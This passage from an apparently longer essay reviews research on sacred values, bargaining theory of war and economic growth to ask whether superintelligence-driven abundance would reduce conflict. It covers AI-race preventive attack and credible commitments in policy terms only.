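As an economist would expect, people who weren't absolutists opposed the compromise less when it came with a material benefit. But the benefit made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence.

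Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on them. Among the students, a concession from Israel roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. If 30 percent would otherwise have felt that way, about 18 percent would after the concession. Among the settlers, a Palestinian concession cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters.

Ginges and colleagues had predicted both results. A payment puts a sacred claim on the same scale as money, and a bigger payment makes this harder to ignore. A concession asks the other side to give up something sacred too, so the deal looks more like a tragic trade-off than a taboo one. People didn't seem more confident that the deal would work when it included a concession, which suggests they cared about the other side's sacrifice itself.

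The first and last rows of the table describe almost the same bargain from opposite sides. In each, Israel gives up the West Bank and the Palestinians give up the right of return. Absolutists on both sides hated this exchange less than a one-sided surrender, though that does not mean they accepted it.

Participants were answering survey questions about hypothetical deals, and the statistical tests checked only for effects in the predicted direction, which makes it easier for a weak result to count as real. The payments were also tiny by the standards of superintelligence, since a billion dollars a year is less than $200 per Israeli. However, the deal in the second row offered peace and prosperity to a whole people, much as Drexler does, and it also made the absolutist settlers angrier.

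### What abundance could offer

Wealth that arrives without conditions shouldn't cause the same anger, because nobody is asking for anything in return. But it doesn't buy a concession either. General growth made it no easier for Prude to pay Lewd, and it doesn't help Ana buy out Ben. If Ana and Ben split the new wealth equally whatever happens to the hill, giving Ben her whole fortune would only double his, however large the expansion. If the temple matters more to Ben than doubling his wealth, Ana can never afford to buy him out.

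She could offer far more if Ben's own share depended on his agreement. On the logarithmic scale, a thousandfold gain is worth ten times as much to him as a doubling. But she would in effect be telling him that he will stay poor unless he gives up his temple, and he would probably take that as a threat.

In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) recruited 1,418 Iranians online for an experiment about nuclear energy. Fourteen percent treated the nuclear programme as sacred, saying that Iran should not stop it however great the benefits. Everyone then judged a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. For some, the deal included $40 billion for Iran, and for others it came with a warning of new sanctions if Iran refused. Among those who held the programme sacred, both the reward and the threat lowered approval of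 the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. The two effects were so similar that Dehghani and colleagues analysed them together. Neither the reward nor the threat affected the responses of the other 86 percent.

Iran's nuclear programme became sacred to some people even though it is much newer than the claims to Jerusalem, so a sacred value doesn't have to be ancient. Dehghani and colleagues point to the government's rhetoric, which presented the programme as part of a long national resistance. The people who held it sacred tended to be more religious and closer to the regime. If a government can make a nuclear programme sacred within a generation, leaders who wanted to resist a settlement after superintelligence could probably do the same with something new.

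The results were less clear for nuclear weapons. In a second experiment, 75 of 579 people (13 percent) called the weapons programme sacred, but neither money nor threats made them angrier. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that Iranians connect nuclear energy more closely than weapons with religion and national pride. But the group who held the weapons programme sacred was small, and a direct comparison didn't clearly show that the two programmes differed. The evidence on energy is also limited, since the effect on approval only just passed a one-sided test.

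Atran, Ginges and Medin worked on both the Iranian and the Israeli–Palestinian studies, and members of the group also wrote about Islamic law in Indonesia and the Babri Mosque in India. Evidence from other researchers mostly concerns how people think about such choices. Hanselmann and Tanner found in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that a choice involving a sacred value can be upsetting without being difficult. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin concluded in *What's bad is easy* (2007) that when people put a money figure on something taboo, the figure expresses how strongly they disapprove and isn't a price. That fits the idea that absolutists aren't holding out for more money, but it doesn't confirm that larger sums make them angrier.

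### How firm are the refusals?

Gibson, in *Making Sense of the Sacred*, describes negotiators who don't believe in sacred values and think that no trade is taboo once the incentives are right. One reason to suspect a bluff is that people can gain by exaggerating, as they could in Kosoy's bargain. If Ben says the temple has infinite value to him, maximising total utility gives him the hill, whatever anyone else wants. If Ana then says the same about a bare hill, both options have infinite total utility, so maximising it no longer favours either one.

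Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, ran seven small experiments to test "protected values", their term for values that people say they would never trade for anything. They describe most of these as "strong opinions, weakly held". In one experiment, people said which harms they would never accept, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, and then tried to think of a benefit that might justify them. The share of absolute refusals fell from 48 to 34 percent, but it stayed the same on matters they hadn't been asked to reconsider.

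In another experiment, 49 people said whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat. Some said it was acceptable only if it did no harm, and others said it was unacceptable even then. These people still approved it 43 percent of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, but only 7.5 percent of the time when the chance was one in ten. If they had really given the harm infinite weight, they would have rejected even the smallest chance of it. The wheat's purpose also mattered. Absolute refusals made up 30 percent of answers when the wheat would mainly raise farmers' profits and lower prices, but 19 percent when it would halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries.

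So people often speak in absolutes without having thought of the hard cases. But "weakly held" goes too far, because about 70 percent of the refusals in the fish experiment did not change after the challenge. The participants were mostly students, answering at home for a few dollars, with no community watching. A settler whose neighbours would call him a traitor has much stronger reasons not to bend. Baron and Leshner note that people often use absolute claims as negotiating ploys, but they don't think the survey answers are mere posturing. Bluffing would also be a strange explanation for what Ginges and colleagues found, because an anonymous respondent gains nothing by getting angrier at a better offer.

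How an offer is described may matter more than its size. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) argues that taboos against particular weapons can weaken in wartime when they conflict with another norm. But *Protected Values*, a study of environmental choices, found that people with strong protected values made the same choices whether the outcomes were described positively or negatively. Wording may therefore mainly influence people whose commitment is moderate.

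### One hill, two faiths

Even people who are willing to compromise may be fighting over something they can't divide. In *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner (2025) argues that believers can't split a holy place or accept a substitute for it. His cases include Jerusalem and Ayodhya in India, where Hindus and Muslims claim the same site. A small act can also start a quarrel. *What Is Sacred Space?* (Hassner, 2021) includes a photograph of a stone circle in Wyoming where Native Americans worship. A Christian visitor had placed a Bible among the stones. Hassner calls this a provocation, although the Bible used up nothing that the worshippers needed.

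In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Sosis thinks this pessimism is right about shrines and wrong about territory. A shrine has clear edges. A holy land is mostly an idea, which may not look much like the territory in dispute, so people can keep the idea whole while their leaders give up some of the ground. From 1972, successive Israeli governments declared Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel transferred Gaza's government to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed the settlers in 2005. Sosis also recalls that Saudi Arabia barred Jews from entering on the grounds that their presence would defile its sacred land, but reluctantly admitted Jewish American soldiers during the first Gulf War, with identity tags marked "Protestant B". This shows that states can bend a sacred rule when they badly need to, but not that the strictest believers agreed.

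The political scientist James Fearon argued in his theory of war that rivals can, in principle, share almost anything by taking turns or paying each other. Suppose sole control of a shrine is worth 100 points to each of two faiths, and control in alternate weeks is worth 60. Both should prefer taking turns to tossing a coin for sole control, which is worth 50 points on average. But Breger (2021) observes that many people on both sides in Jerusalem see control as all or nothing, and that some feel a place loses its sacredness if the other side even sets foot there. For them, alternate weeks might be worth only 10 points. The coin toss would then be better for both, but the losers would permanently give up something they consider priceless.

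Some arrangements have worked by separating things that people usually want together. Hassner counts Jerusalem in 1967 among the successful compromises. After capturing the Old City, Israel kept overall control of the Temple Mount but left a Muslim authority to run the site, and Jews could visit but not pray there. This gave each side something it cared about without any payment, but it hasn't ended the conflict. In 2021, according to Breger, Hamas began firing missiles at Israel after seeing pictures of Israeli troops entering the mosque compound.

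Superintelligence could perhaps supply an atom-for-atom copy of a shrine, but Sosis explains why this wouldn't be enough. Holy water looks, tastes and reacts like any other water, and it is holy because of the ritual and what people say about it. *Stratified Utopia* accepts that neither a simulation nor a similar site elsewhere would satisfy people who care about Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges. Engineers couldn't make a copy sacred, but believers might in time, if clergy blessed it and pilgrims came. Religions do absorb new things, often by adding them to old ones, as when missionaries kept the dates of pagan festivals.

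The essay also suggests that long conversations with a superintelligence about physics might weaken people's attachment to particular places and objects, which could end a dispute over a shrine. But if an AI talked Ben out of caring about the hill, the value he holds today would still not have been satisfied, and he might well refuse the conversation if he knew it would change his mind.

There is better evidence for apologies than for copies. In an interview that Ginges and colleagues quote, the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad said in 2006 that Israel should first apologise for the Palestinian tragedy of 1948, "and then we can talk about negotiating over our right of return". Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said much the same about Hamas recognising Israel as a Jewish state. *Reframing Sacred Values*, which draws on interviews with leaders as well as surveys, also suggests that changes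 in how each side describes the conflict could help. But for Hamad and Ben Israel, the gesture would only open negotiations, and one side would still have to give up land or a claim to return. An apology also costs no money, so lack of wealth isn't what stops governments from making one.

### When the wealth is the objection

People who think it wrong to build superintelligence, or to redesign human nature, object to the source of the wealth, so for them the expansion brings a loss as well as a gain. Suppose a woman's utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth, minus 10 points if anyone builds superintelligence. Becoming a thousand times richer gives her only 6.91 points, which leaves her worse off. She would need to be about 22,000 times richer to break even. If more money adds nothing once she has ten times her present wealth, she can gain at most 2.3 points, and no amount of growth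 makes up for her loss. This limit on what she can gain from wealth makes her harder to compensate, as it does for people who care about their rank.

She might also refuse the money. Baron and Leshner note that people with a protected value for forests think they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would change nothing. A universal dividend from superintelligence would make everyone a shareholder. She would feel complicit if she accepted it, and a larger dividend might make that worse. If she declined, she would gain nothing to offset her loss.

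It is hard to say how many people would feel this way. When Baron and Leshner asked 50 students in Philadelphia about raising children's intelligence through genetic engineering, half said it was never acceptable, no matter how great the benefits. About half of those could think of an exception when pressed. The sample was tiny, the result is more than 25 years old, and opinions about one kind of genetic engineering are weak evidence of how people would view superintelligence. But if the share were 14 percent, as it was for the Iranians asked about nuclear energy, more than a billion people might count the expansion as a loss, and it would be hard to claim that "almost everyone" had gained.

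But much opposition to superintelligence is about danger, and the wheat experiment suggests that some people who sound absolute about a danger will accept a small enough risk. One could ask opponents whether they would still object if they were certain that superintelligence was safe and that everyone would share in its benefits. Some, but probably not all, would change their minds, as with Tetlock's question about organ markets. Other objections, such as Pope Leo XIV's worry about human responsibility, concern neither danger nor how the benefits are shared, so a dividend wouldn't address them.

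Supporters of superintelligence could promise cures for dying children instead of wealth for everyone, which would present opponents with a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one. This would be a fair description if superintelligence could cure these children. Baron and Leshner cite earlier findings that some people who won't destroy a forest for economic gain would do so to prevent a loss. The promise of cures might persuade many undecided people, but someone who believes that humans have no right to build such a mind may see the cures as another temptation.

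Once someone has built superintelligence, the objectors can no longer prevent anything by refusing the dividend, so many might take it. A later observer could conclude that they had gained, but they could still have lost compared with today, which is the baseline Drexler uses.

If the Israeli–Palestinian findings carry over to this dispute, offering such people a larger dividend is the wrong approach. They might respond better if the builders gave up something the builders themselves valued, such as any plan to redesign human beings. That could satisfy someone who mainly fears for human nature, but not someone who thinks building superintelligence is itself wrong, because the only concession that person wants is for nobody to build it.

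## Would people who could all gain still fight?

Rivals who want only wealth may still fight over it, even when they would all do better to share. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that war always destroys something. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any division that gives each more than $30. A stronger state can demand more, but there is still a range of deals that both prefer to fighting.

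On this account, rivals have nearly always been able to gain by sharing but have often fought anyway. A thousandfold expansion would increase what they could gain from a deal. Whether it would bring peace depends on what has stopped them from making deals.

### Why rivals miss a deal that both prefer

Fearon gives three reasons why rational leaders might fail to agree. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and reason to mislead the other about it. If both states are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Japanese couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians would not have believed boasts and explaining the plan of attack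 would have spoiled it.

Delaney (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies this to superintelligence. Satellites can show how large a rival's data centres are, but not which algorithms run inside them. Drexler counts on uncertainty to make rivals cautious, which works if both sides realise how little they know. The danger is greater if each government secretly believes it is ahead.

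The second reason is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can trust the other not to.

Fearon finds the third reason, indivisible stakes, less convincing, because states can usually add payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that it isn't a separate reason. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over something that nobody can split. Both sides would do better to draw lots with those odds, since nothing would be destroyed, but the loser of the draw could still go to war. This argument fits a disputed throne better than a holy place, where believers may see the draw itself as a betrayal.

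Powell accepts that private information can help explain war, but he gives commitment problems a larger role. After a few years of civil war, each side usually knows roughly what the other can do, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Before the Second World War, Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims, and what it learned made it more willing to fight.

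Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause several seemingly unrelated kinds of war. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and one side's chance of victory is about to rise by D. If the other side cares enough about the future, it will attack first whenever D × (1 − d) is greater than d. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to prompt an attack.

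Fearon says a weakening side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing power for this reason. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later.

### A promise that B can't rely on

Superintelligence could shift power further and faster than Russia's army did. Delaney thinks a country that developed it alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, one that left no other country able to constrain it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt such an advantage is possible, but point out that rivals might attack merely because they feared one.

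Suppose A and B again hold 0.5 units each, both have logarithmic utility, and A will soon have superintelligence. A offers B half of the 1,000 units to come. B could instead attack now, with an even chance of winning. The war would halve the future total, so the winner would have about 500 units and the loser would have 0.05, a tenth of what it has today.

| What happens | A's units | B's units | A's gain in utility | B's gain in utility |
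|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | 500 | 500 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| B attacks now | 500 or 0.05 | 0.05 or 500 | 2.30 on average | 2.30 on average |
| A breaks its promise | 999.5 | 0.5 | 7.60 | 0 |

Both sides much prefer the deal to war. But once A has superintelligence and B can't resist, A does better by keeping everything except B's original 0.5 units. B expects this, so it must choose between a war worth 2.30 and a peace worth nothing, and it attacks. A ends up with 2.30 instead of 6.91, and would gladly have bound itself to the deal if it could. Paying B in advance wouldn't help, because even everything A owns today would gain B only 0.69, less than it gets from war.

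In this example, B attacks because of the expansion. The more wealth is coming, the more B loses by being shut out of it. If the total were going to grow by only half, the winner of an equally destructive war would have 0.75 units, war would be worth −0.95 to B, and B would rather stay where it was.

With abundance, a small guarantee would also be enough to prevent war. War is worth as much to B as having 5 units for certain, so B would keep the peace if it could count on slightly more than 0.5 percent of the total. It would also hold back if it thought A was at least a third likely to honour the equal split. If B expected A to stop at 90 percent, as in Drexler's calculation, it would attack only if it was 83 percent sure of winning. But if B's utility were linear, war would be worth about 250 units to it, and A would have to guarantee it a quarter of everything.

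The example assumes that one side wins the war. If the war had an even chance of ruining both sides, leaving each with 0.05 units, B would gain nothing on average by attacking. Nuclear weapons make such an outcome easy to imagine. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AI that matches or exceeds human performance than to stop another state from gaining a monopoly. Powell's reasoning can explain that too. Once A has a monopoly, B is the side whose power is about to rise, and B can't promise how it would behave after catching up.

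### Saving for a larger share

The prospect of abundance can also start a wasteful but nonviolent contest. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to replace all human labour at some unknown date. After that, productivity grows by 30 percent a year, and whoever controls the AI receives the wages that people used to earn. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the AI arrives. In the main version of the model, a household with 10 percent more wealth gets 10 percent more AI labour.

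Every household therefore has a reason to save more than the others. But they all reason the same way and save the same amount, so they give up consumption and their shares stay the same. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma.

Interest rates show how intense the contest is. Only productive capital counts towards a household's share, so bonds must pay more to be worth holding. With arrival dates based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, the one-year interest rate starts at 9.85 percent. With dates from the forecasting site Metaculus, which put more weight on the next few years, it starts at 16.34 percent. If households were going to get equal shares of AI labour regardless of wealth, the rate would be about 3 percent in both cases. Households in the main version also start by saving about 80 percent of the economy's output. Maresca admits that this is extreme and that real people would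 probably respond less.

The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour, so one household can get more of it only at another's expense. The contest would probably be weaker if people could build more AI. But these households have the same logarithmic utility that Drexler uses, and they compete even though they expect to become vastly richer. Competition stops only when shares no longer depend on wealth. People could avoid the race if they settled beforehand how to divide AI labour and everyone believed the division would hold.

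### Threats

Someone can also gain by threatening harm. In Forethought's example, Bob cares deeply about animal cruelty and Alice doesn't. If Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob pays her, he may well pay, and she can spend the money on things he considers worthless. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

Wealth makes such threats bigger. With a thousand times the resources, Alice can threaten a thousand times as many animals, and Bob has a thousand times as much to hand over. This kind of extortion works on people who care what happens to others, but not on people who care only about their own comfort, provided their homes are secure. Forethought adds that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to those who do.

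Threats that fail may do the most damage. Bob has an incentive to pretend he cares less than he does, or to commit to never giving in. If Alice misjudges him, she may have to carry out her threat. Forethought warns that using even a small share of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the value of the future, because some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than the good things that would make up for them. If harm took a hundredth of the resources needed for an equal amount of good, using 1 percent of all resources for harm would cancel out everything achieved with the other 99 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in depth, and that researchers publish little about them because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

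The iron-clad contracts that Forethought hopes for would prevent broken promises by letting A bind itself to share with B. But the same technology could make threats worse by letting Alice bind herself to carry out hers. A legal system could enforce commitments to share and forbid commitments to carry out threats, though Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to such a system or that it would last. Its judges would also have to decide what counts as extortion, since Alice might say that she had always planned to build a cruel farm and was only offering to give it up for a price.

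### Making promises believable

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Spending a lot of money to show goodwill doesn't work, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack and would spend just as much. Promises by current leaders are also weak evidence, because those leaders may be replaced, or their intentions may change once they have overwhelming power.

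A country could also leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if it broke its promise. Abundance makes it hard to provide a large enough deposit. In the earlier example, A gains 499.5 units by breaking its promise, so the deposit would have to be worth about that much, but A owns only 0.5 units today. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that grows with the economy, or one of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A country could also keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the country attacked a rival.

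The proposals differ a good deal in how much they depend on future technology.

| Proposal | What already exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that AI enforces | Ordinary contracts and courts, which can't restrain a dominant state | Superintelligence that both sides trust to enforce them |
| Checking what a rival's AI can do | Early verification methods and satellite images of data centres | Tests that don't expose secrets, and a way to rule out hidden systems |
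| Limits built into AI chips | Designs | Working hardware, perhaps several years away |
| AI that refuses to help subjugate other countries | Written rules that developers train their models to follow | A way to guarantee that a model, and the models it helps to build, will obey |
| Deposits of chips abroad | The chips and remote access to them | Political will, and a deposit large enough to matter |
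| Weapons that can fire only in defence | Locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons | Systems that can reliably recognise aggression |
| Lie detection for leaders | No method reliable enough to build a treaty on | A large advance, which AI might bring |

Most of the stronger remedies need technology that advanced AI might have to invent. They may come too late, because B has most reason to attack before A gets superintelligence. If A could build a trustworthy enforcer only after becoming dominant, B would have to trust A until then. The problem would be smaller if progress were gradual and both sides had capable AI well before either could dominate.

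The weaker remedies may still be worth having. Patell and Guest argue that rivals won't be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. A modest increase in trust could then be enough to prevent an attack. The example of B supports this, since B needed only a one-in-three chance that A would keep its word. Several of these measures, such as giving Congress more say over first strikes and appointing officials with a record of restraint, require no new technology.

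### Defence instead of trust

Drexler's main answer is the advanced defensive systems mentioned earlier, which would let B keep what it had however powerful A became. Superintelligence would then cause a smaller shift in military power, so Powell's condition for war would be harder to meet.

*Coercive Cooperation* explains how rivals might come to accept defences that make both sides secure. Drexler expects governments to resist at first because they don't know that such defences are possible, their armed forces are organised around winning, and each fears that the other will exploit any concession. A government that understands the opportunity should therefore put pressure on its rival to accept security for both. Drexler borrows a distinction between threats and warnings from the economist Thomas Schelling. A government makes a threat when it promises to punish a rival in a way that would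 also badly harm itself, and the rival may not believe it. It gives a warning when it says it will do something it would do anyway, such as defend its own territory. Drexler wants governments to rely mainly on warnings about where an arms race leads.

Drexler says that if a rival rejected mutual security despite understanding that it was feasible, more military preparation would be a natural response and not a punishment. This distinction is useful, but the rival might find it hard to see. Drexler also accepts that governments will go on using threats, despite their side effects.

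Each side would need to check that the other's weapons were defensive. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes what Drexler calls structured transparency, in which inspectors learn specific facts without seeing everything else. Its tools include automatic redaction, limits on what inspectors may ask, and permissions that several parties must grant together. Versions of these tools could work with existing software, but the defences themselves depend on AI that can design complex weapons and on factories that can produce them quickly and in huge numbers.

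Drexler's evidence that defence would win is thin. He calls it a truism that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", and gives the example of AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere to stop anyone from making a pandemic virus. But rivals would still have to agree to let somebody install such a system, and he acknowledges that surveillance on this scale suggests dystopia. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a strategy called AGI Rideout that could start sooner. It would increase the resilience of the systems AI depends on and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

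Even if perfect defences made B secure, they would not give it a share of the new wealth. If B could no longer win by attacking, it would lose its only means of making A share. A could then keep 999.5 units and leave B with its original 0.5 without provoking a war.

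## What has past growth done to conflicts over values?

Rich countries have already gone through part of a thousandfold expansion. Average income per head in the United States rose from $1,980 in 1820 to $43,000 in 2000, after adjusting for inflation, according to Religion & Liberty Online's *The moral consequences of economic growth*. That is nearly a 22-fold rise, or about four and a half of the ten doublings in a thousandfold expansion. If growth eases conflicts over values, there should be signs of it by now. There are some, but there is also evidence that richer people give moral disputes more weight and that some kinds of new wealth lead to violence.

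### Rising incomes and tolerance

In *The Moral Case for Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that countries usually become more tolerant, fairer and more democratic while living standards are rising for most of their citizens, and often become less so when living standards stagnate. His explanation, in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (2007), is that people judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with their own past and with those around them. If success in one comparison can partly make up for failure in the other, a woman who lives much better than her parents did will care less about outdoing her neighbours and feel less threatened when immigrants or minorities get ahead.

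Friedman's fullest example is how Americans have treated immigrants.

| Period | Economy | Attitudes to immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| After the Civil War | Strong industrial growth | The anti-immigrant violence of the 1850s largely disappears |
| 1880s and 1890s | Long agricultural depression | Ugly agitation returns |
| After 1900 | Growth returns | The public mood becomes more welcoming |
| Early 1920s | Two downturns | Congress passes discriminatory restrictions in 1921 and 1924 |
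| 1965 | Long expansion | Congress reforms immigration law |
| Late 1980s and early 1990s | Stagnating incomes | A backlash in states including California, Florida and Texas |
| Mid to late 1990s | Strong growth | The issue fades from national politics |

The pattern is suggestive, but Friedman chose these episodes knowing how they turned out, and he names several from other times and places that don't fit. The most important is the 1930s, when the Depression made American democracy stronger and more open. He suggests that the distress was so severe and widespread that Americans felt they were all in trouble together. He also says the Depression hit Germany harder than any other European country, but there it helped the Nazi Party, which had won only 2.8 percent of the vote in 1928. To explain both cases, we need something besides income, such as the strength of each country's institutions.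 *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006), a review of Friedman's book-length argument, says he offers considerable evidence, not all of it convincing.

Even if Friedman is right, the benefit depends on people continuing to get richer. He writes that "merely being rich is no bar" to a return of intolerance once enough people feel they are no longer getting ahead. Abundance would then calm people mainly while it was arriving, which might take less than a year. Afterwards, people would get used to their new standard of living and go back to comparing themselves with each other. Further growth could postpone this, but a second thousandfold expansion would need about a hundred times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun.

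The gains also have to reach most people. Friedman blames much of the intolerance in American politics in the early 1990s on two decades in which the typical family's income barely grew. Shared growth may make people more generous, but someone has to share the gains before they can have that effect.

One of Friedman's predictions has not come true so far. In 2007 China's income per head had been growing by 7 percent a year for a quarter of a century, and he thought the country would probably move towards democracy if this continued. China has since become much richer, but in 2026 it was still a one-party state.

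### Seeing other people's gains as losses

Drexler's hope depends on rivals no longer assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) measured this assumption, called zero-sum thinking, among 20,400 US residents. They asked whether gains for some come at the expense of others in four settings: citizens and non-citizens, countries that trade, ethnic groups, and income classes. They then combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

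Older Americans scored lower on zero-sum thinking than younger ones, and they had also grown up when incomes were rising faster. The incomes of the poorer half of Americans grew by 12 to 88 percent a decade before 1970, but have changed by between minus 5 and 14 percent a decade since then. Age alone might explain the difference in scores, so Chinoy and colleagues turned to the World Values Survey, which has collected answers to similar questions in many countries since 1981. They analyzed 91,029 people's answers to one question about zero-sum thinking, controlling for age, sex, year of birth and country. Each extra percentage point of annual growth during a person's first twenty years was associated with a score about 0.004 lower.

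That is a small effect. If an economy grew a thousandfold during someone's first twenty years, growth would average about 41 percent a year. If the same straight line held at that rate, that person's score would be roughly 0.34 instead of 0.49, but the rate is about eight times the highest on the researchers' graph. Growth may also not be the cause, since a war can both ruin an economy and teach children that other groups' gains are their own losses.

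Chinoy and colleagues found a clearer pattern in family histories. For each step that Americans had risen above their parents on a five-point scale of relative income, they scored about 0.02 lower on zero-sum thinking, roughly what five or six extra percentage points of annual growth would predict. Abundance can't move everyone up this scale, because it measures income compared with other families. But Americans who had fallen below their parents did not show significantly more zero-sum thinking. If that is right, even a thorough reshuffling of wealth might reduce zero-sum thinking overall, though the people who fell would probably object to it for other reasons.

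Less zero-sum thinking wouldn't necessarily make it easier to agree on how to share the gains. People who score low on the zero-sum index are more open to immigration but less supportive of redistributing income from rich to poor. A generation raised during a boom might be more open to outsiders and also see less need to tax the owners of the AI systems.

Old injustices also seem to have lasting effects. Americans who grew up in recent times in a county where half the people were enslaved in 1860 score about 0.02 higher than those from counties without slavery. That difference is about as large as the drop that comes with one step up the income scale, and it has lasted for more than 150 years.

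### Values when survival feels safe

The World Values Survey also provides evidence of a broader shift from what the political scientist Ronald Inglehart calls "materialist" priorities, such as economic and physical security, to "postmaterialist" ones, such as autonomy and the quality of life. He argues in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values* (2007) that people who grow up taking survival for granted care more about autonomy. In six West European countries around 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by twelve to one among people aged 65 or older. Among those born after the Second World War, postmaterialists were slightly ahead.

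Inglehart sees this as part of a wider shift from survival values to self-expression values. In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2011) describe societies with strong survival values as low in trust and often intolerant of out-groups such as foreigners and gay people. Societies that emphasise self-expression are more trusting and tolerant, so nosy preferences are probably weaker there.

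But both this shift and the effect of growth on zero-sum thinking seem to depend largely on what people experience when they are young. If abundance came within a few years, the adults who had to agree on how to divide it would have grown up in a much poorer world. Their children might be more tolerant, but by then the division might be permanent.

It is also unclear whether wealth comes before tolerance. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* describes one theory in which people turn to individualism and respect for diversity only after they become prosperous, and another in which economies couldn't develop until reason and humanism had replaced ethnocentrism and strict religious custom. If tolerance came first, making an intolerant society a thousand times richer might not make it tolerant.

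Growth has not brought the world's values together, either. *Worldwide divergence of values* compares 40 survey items across 76 countries and finds that countries' values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, although neighbouring countries became more alike. The gap widened most on tolerance and openness, as rich Western countries pulled away from the rest. People in those countries may find it easier to live with each other than their grandparents did, but a settlement after superintelligence would have to include everyone, and the world is now more divided on these questions.

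### Voters who can afford their values

People who no longer worry about survival may also have more energy for moral disputes. Inglehart expected politics in rich countries to shift from class conflict over income and ownership to cultural conflict over issues such as abortion and the environment. Voters who feel secure may care more about gay rights than wages, whether they support those rights or oppose them.

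In *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023) tested whether richer voters give more weight to social issues. They asked 1,198 American voters to divide 100 points among ten issues by how much each mattered to their choice of candidate. Five issues were economic, including taxes and health care, and five were social, including abortion and immigration. Voters with household incomes below $10,000 gave each social issue about 8.4 points, while those with at least $150,000 gave each about 9.5, or 13 percent more.

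The total for the five social issues rose from about 42 points at the bottom of the income scale to 48 at the top. Religion made a bigger difference, as the most religious voters gave each social issue about 3 points more than the least religious did. If points kept rising with the logarithm of income, as they do in this survey, a thousandfold increase in income would raise the average voter's total for social issues from 45 to about 58. Economic issues would still matter a good deal. However, the survey compares rich and poor people at one moment, so the cause could be their rank rather than their wealth, and rank wouldn't change if everyone became richer together.

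Voting shows the same pattern. Enke and colleagues compared rich voters who hold liberal moral views with poor voters who hold conservative ones. Both groups have to choose between their values and their economic interests. In two larger surveys, the rich liberals were about 35 percent more likely to vote Democratic than the poor conservatives were to vote Republican.

Enke and colleagues also model what happens when everybody's income rises by the same factor, as in Drexler's picture of billionaires with starships. Economic interests stay the same because they depend on relative income, but everyone gives more weight to values. Poor moral conservatives then move towards the Republicans and rich moral liberals towards the Democrats, so morality divides the parties more than class does. They admit that American growth was not this even. Rich moral liberals got richer, but poor moral conservatives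 largely did not, so something else must have helped to move those conservatives towards the Republicans.

The model assumes that people give their values more weight as they get richer. Enke and colleagues point out that diminishing marginal utility doesn't guarantee this, because richer people also have more income to tax. With logarithmic utility, a 10 percent tax lowers utility by 0.105 points at any income, so a voter who became a thousand times richer would mind it just as much. She would mind it less only if her material wants were closer to satiable. In Drexler's argument, satiable wants also do the most to reduce conflict over resources, so they may leave people freer to fight over morals.

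### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Most of these disputes are settled by voting, but changes in income can also lead to killing. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) studied when this happens, using records of Colombia's civil war from more than 950 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. World prices for coffee and oil moved for reasons that had little to do with the war, so they could compare areas that produced a lot of each with areas that did not.

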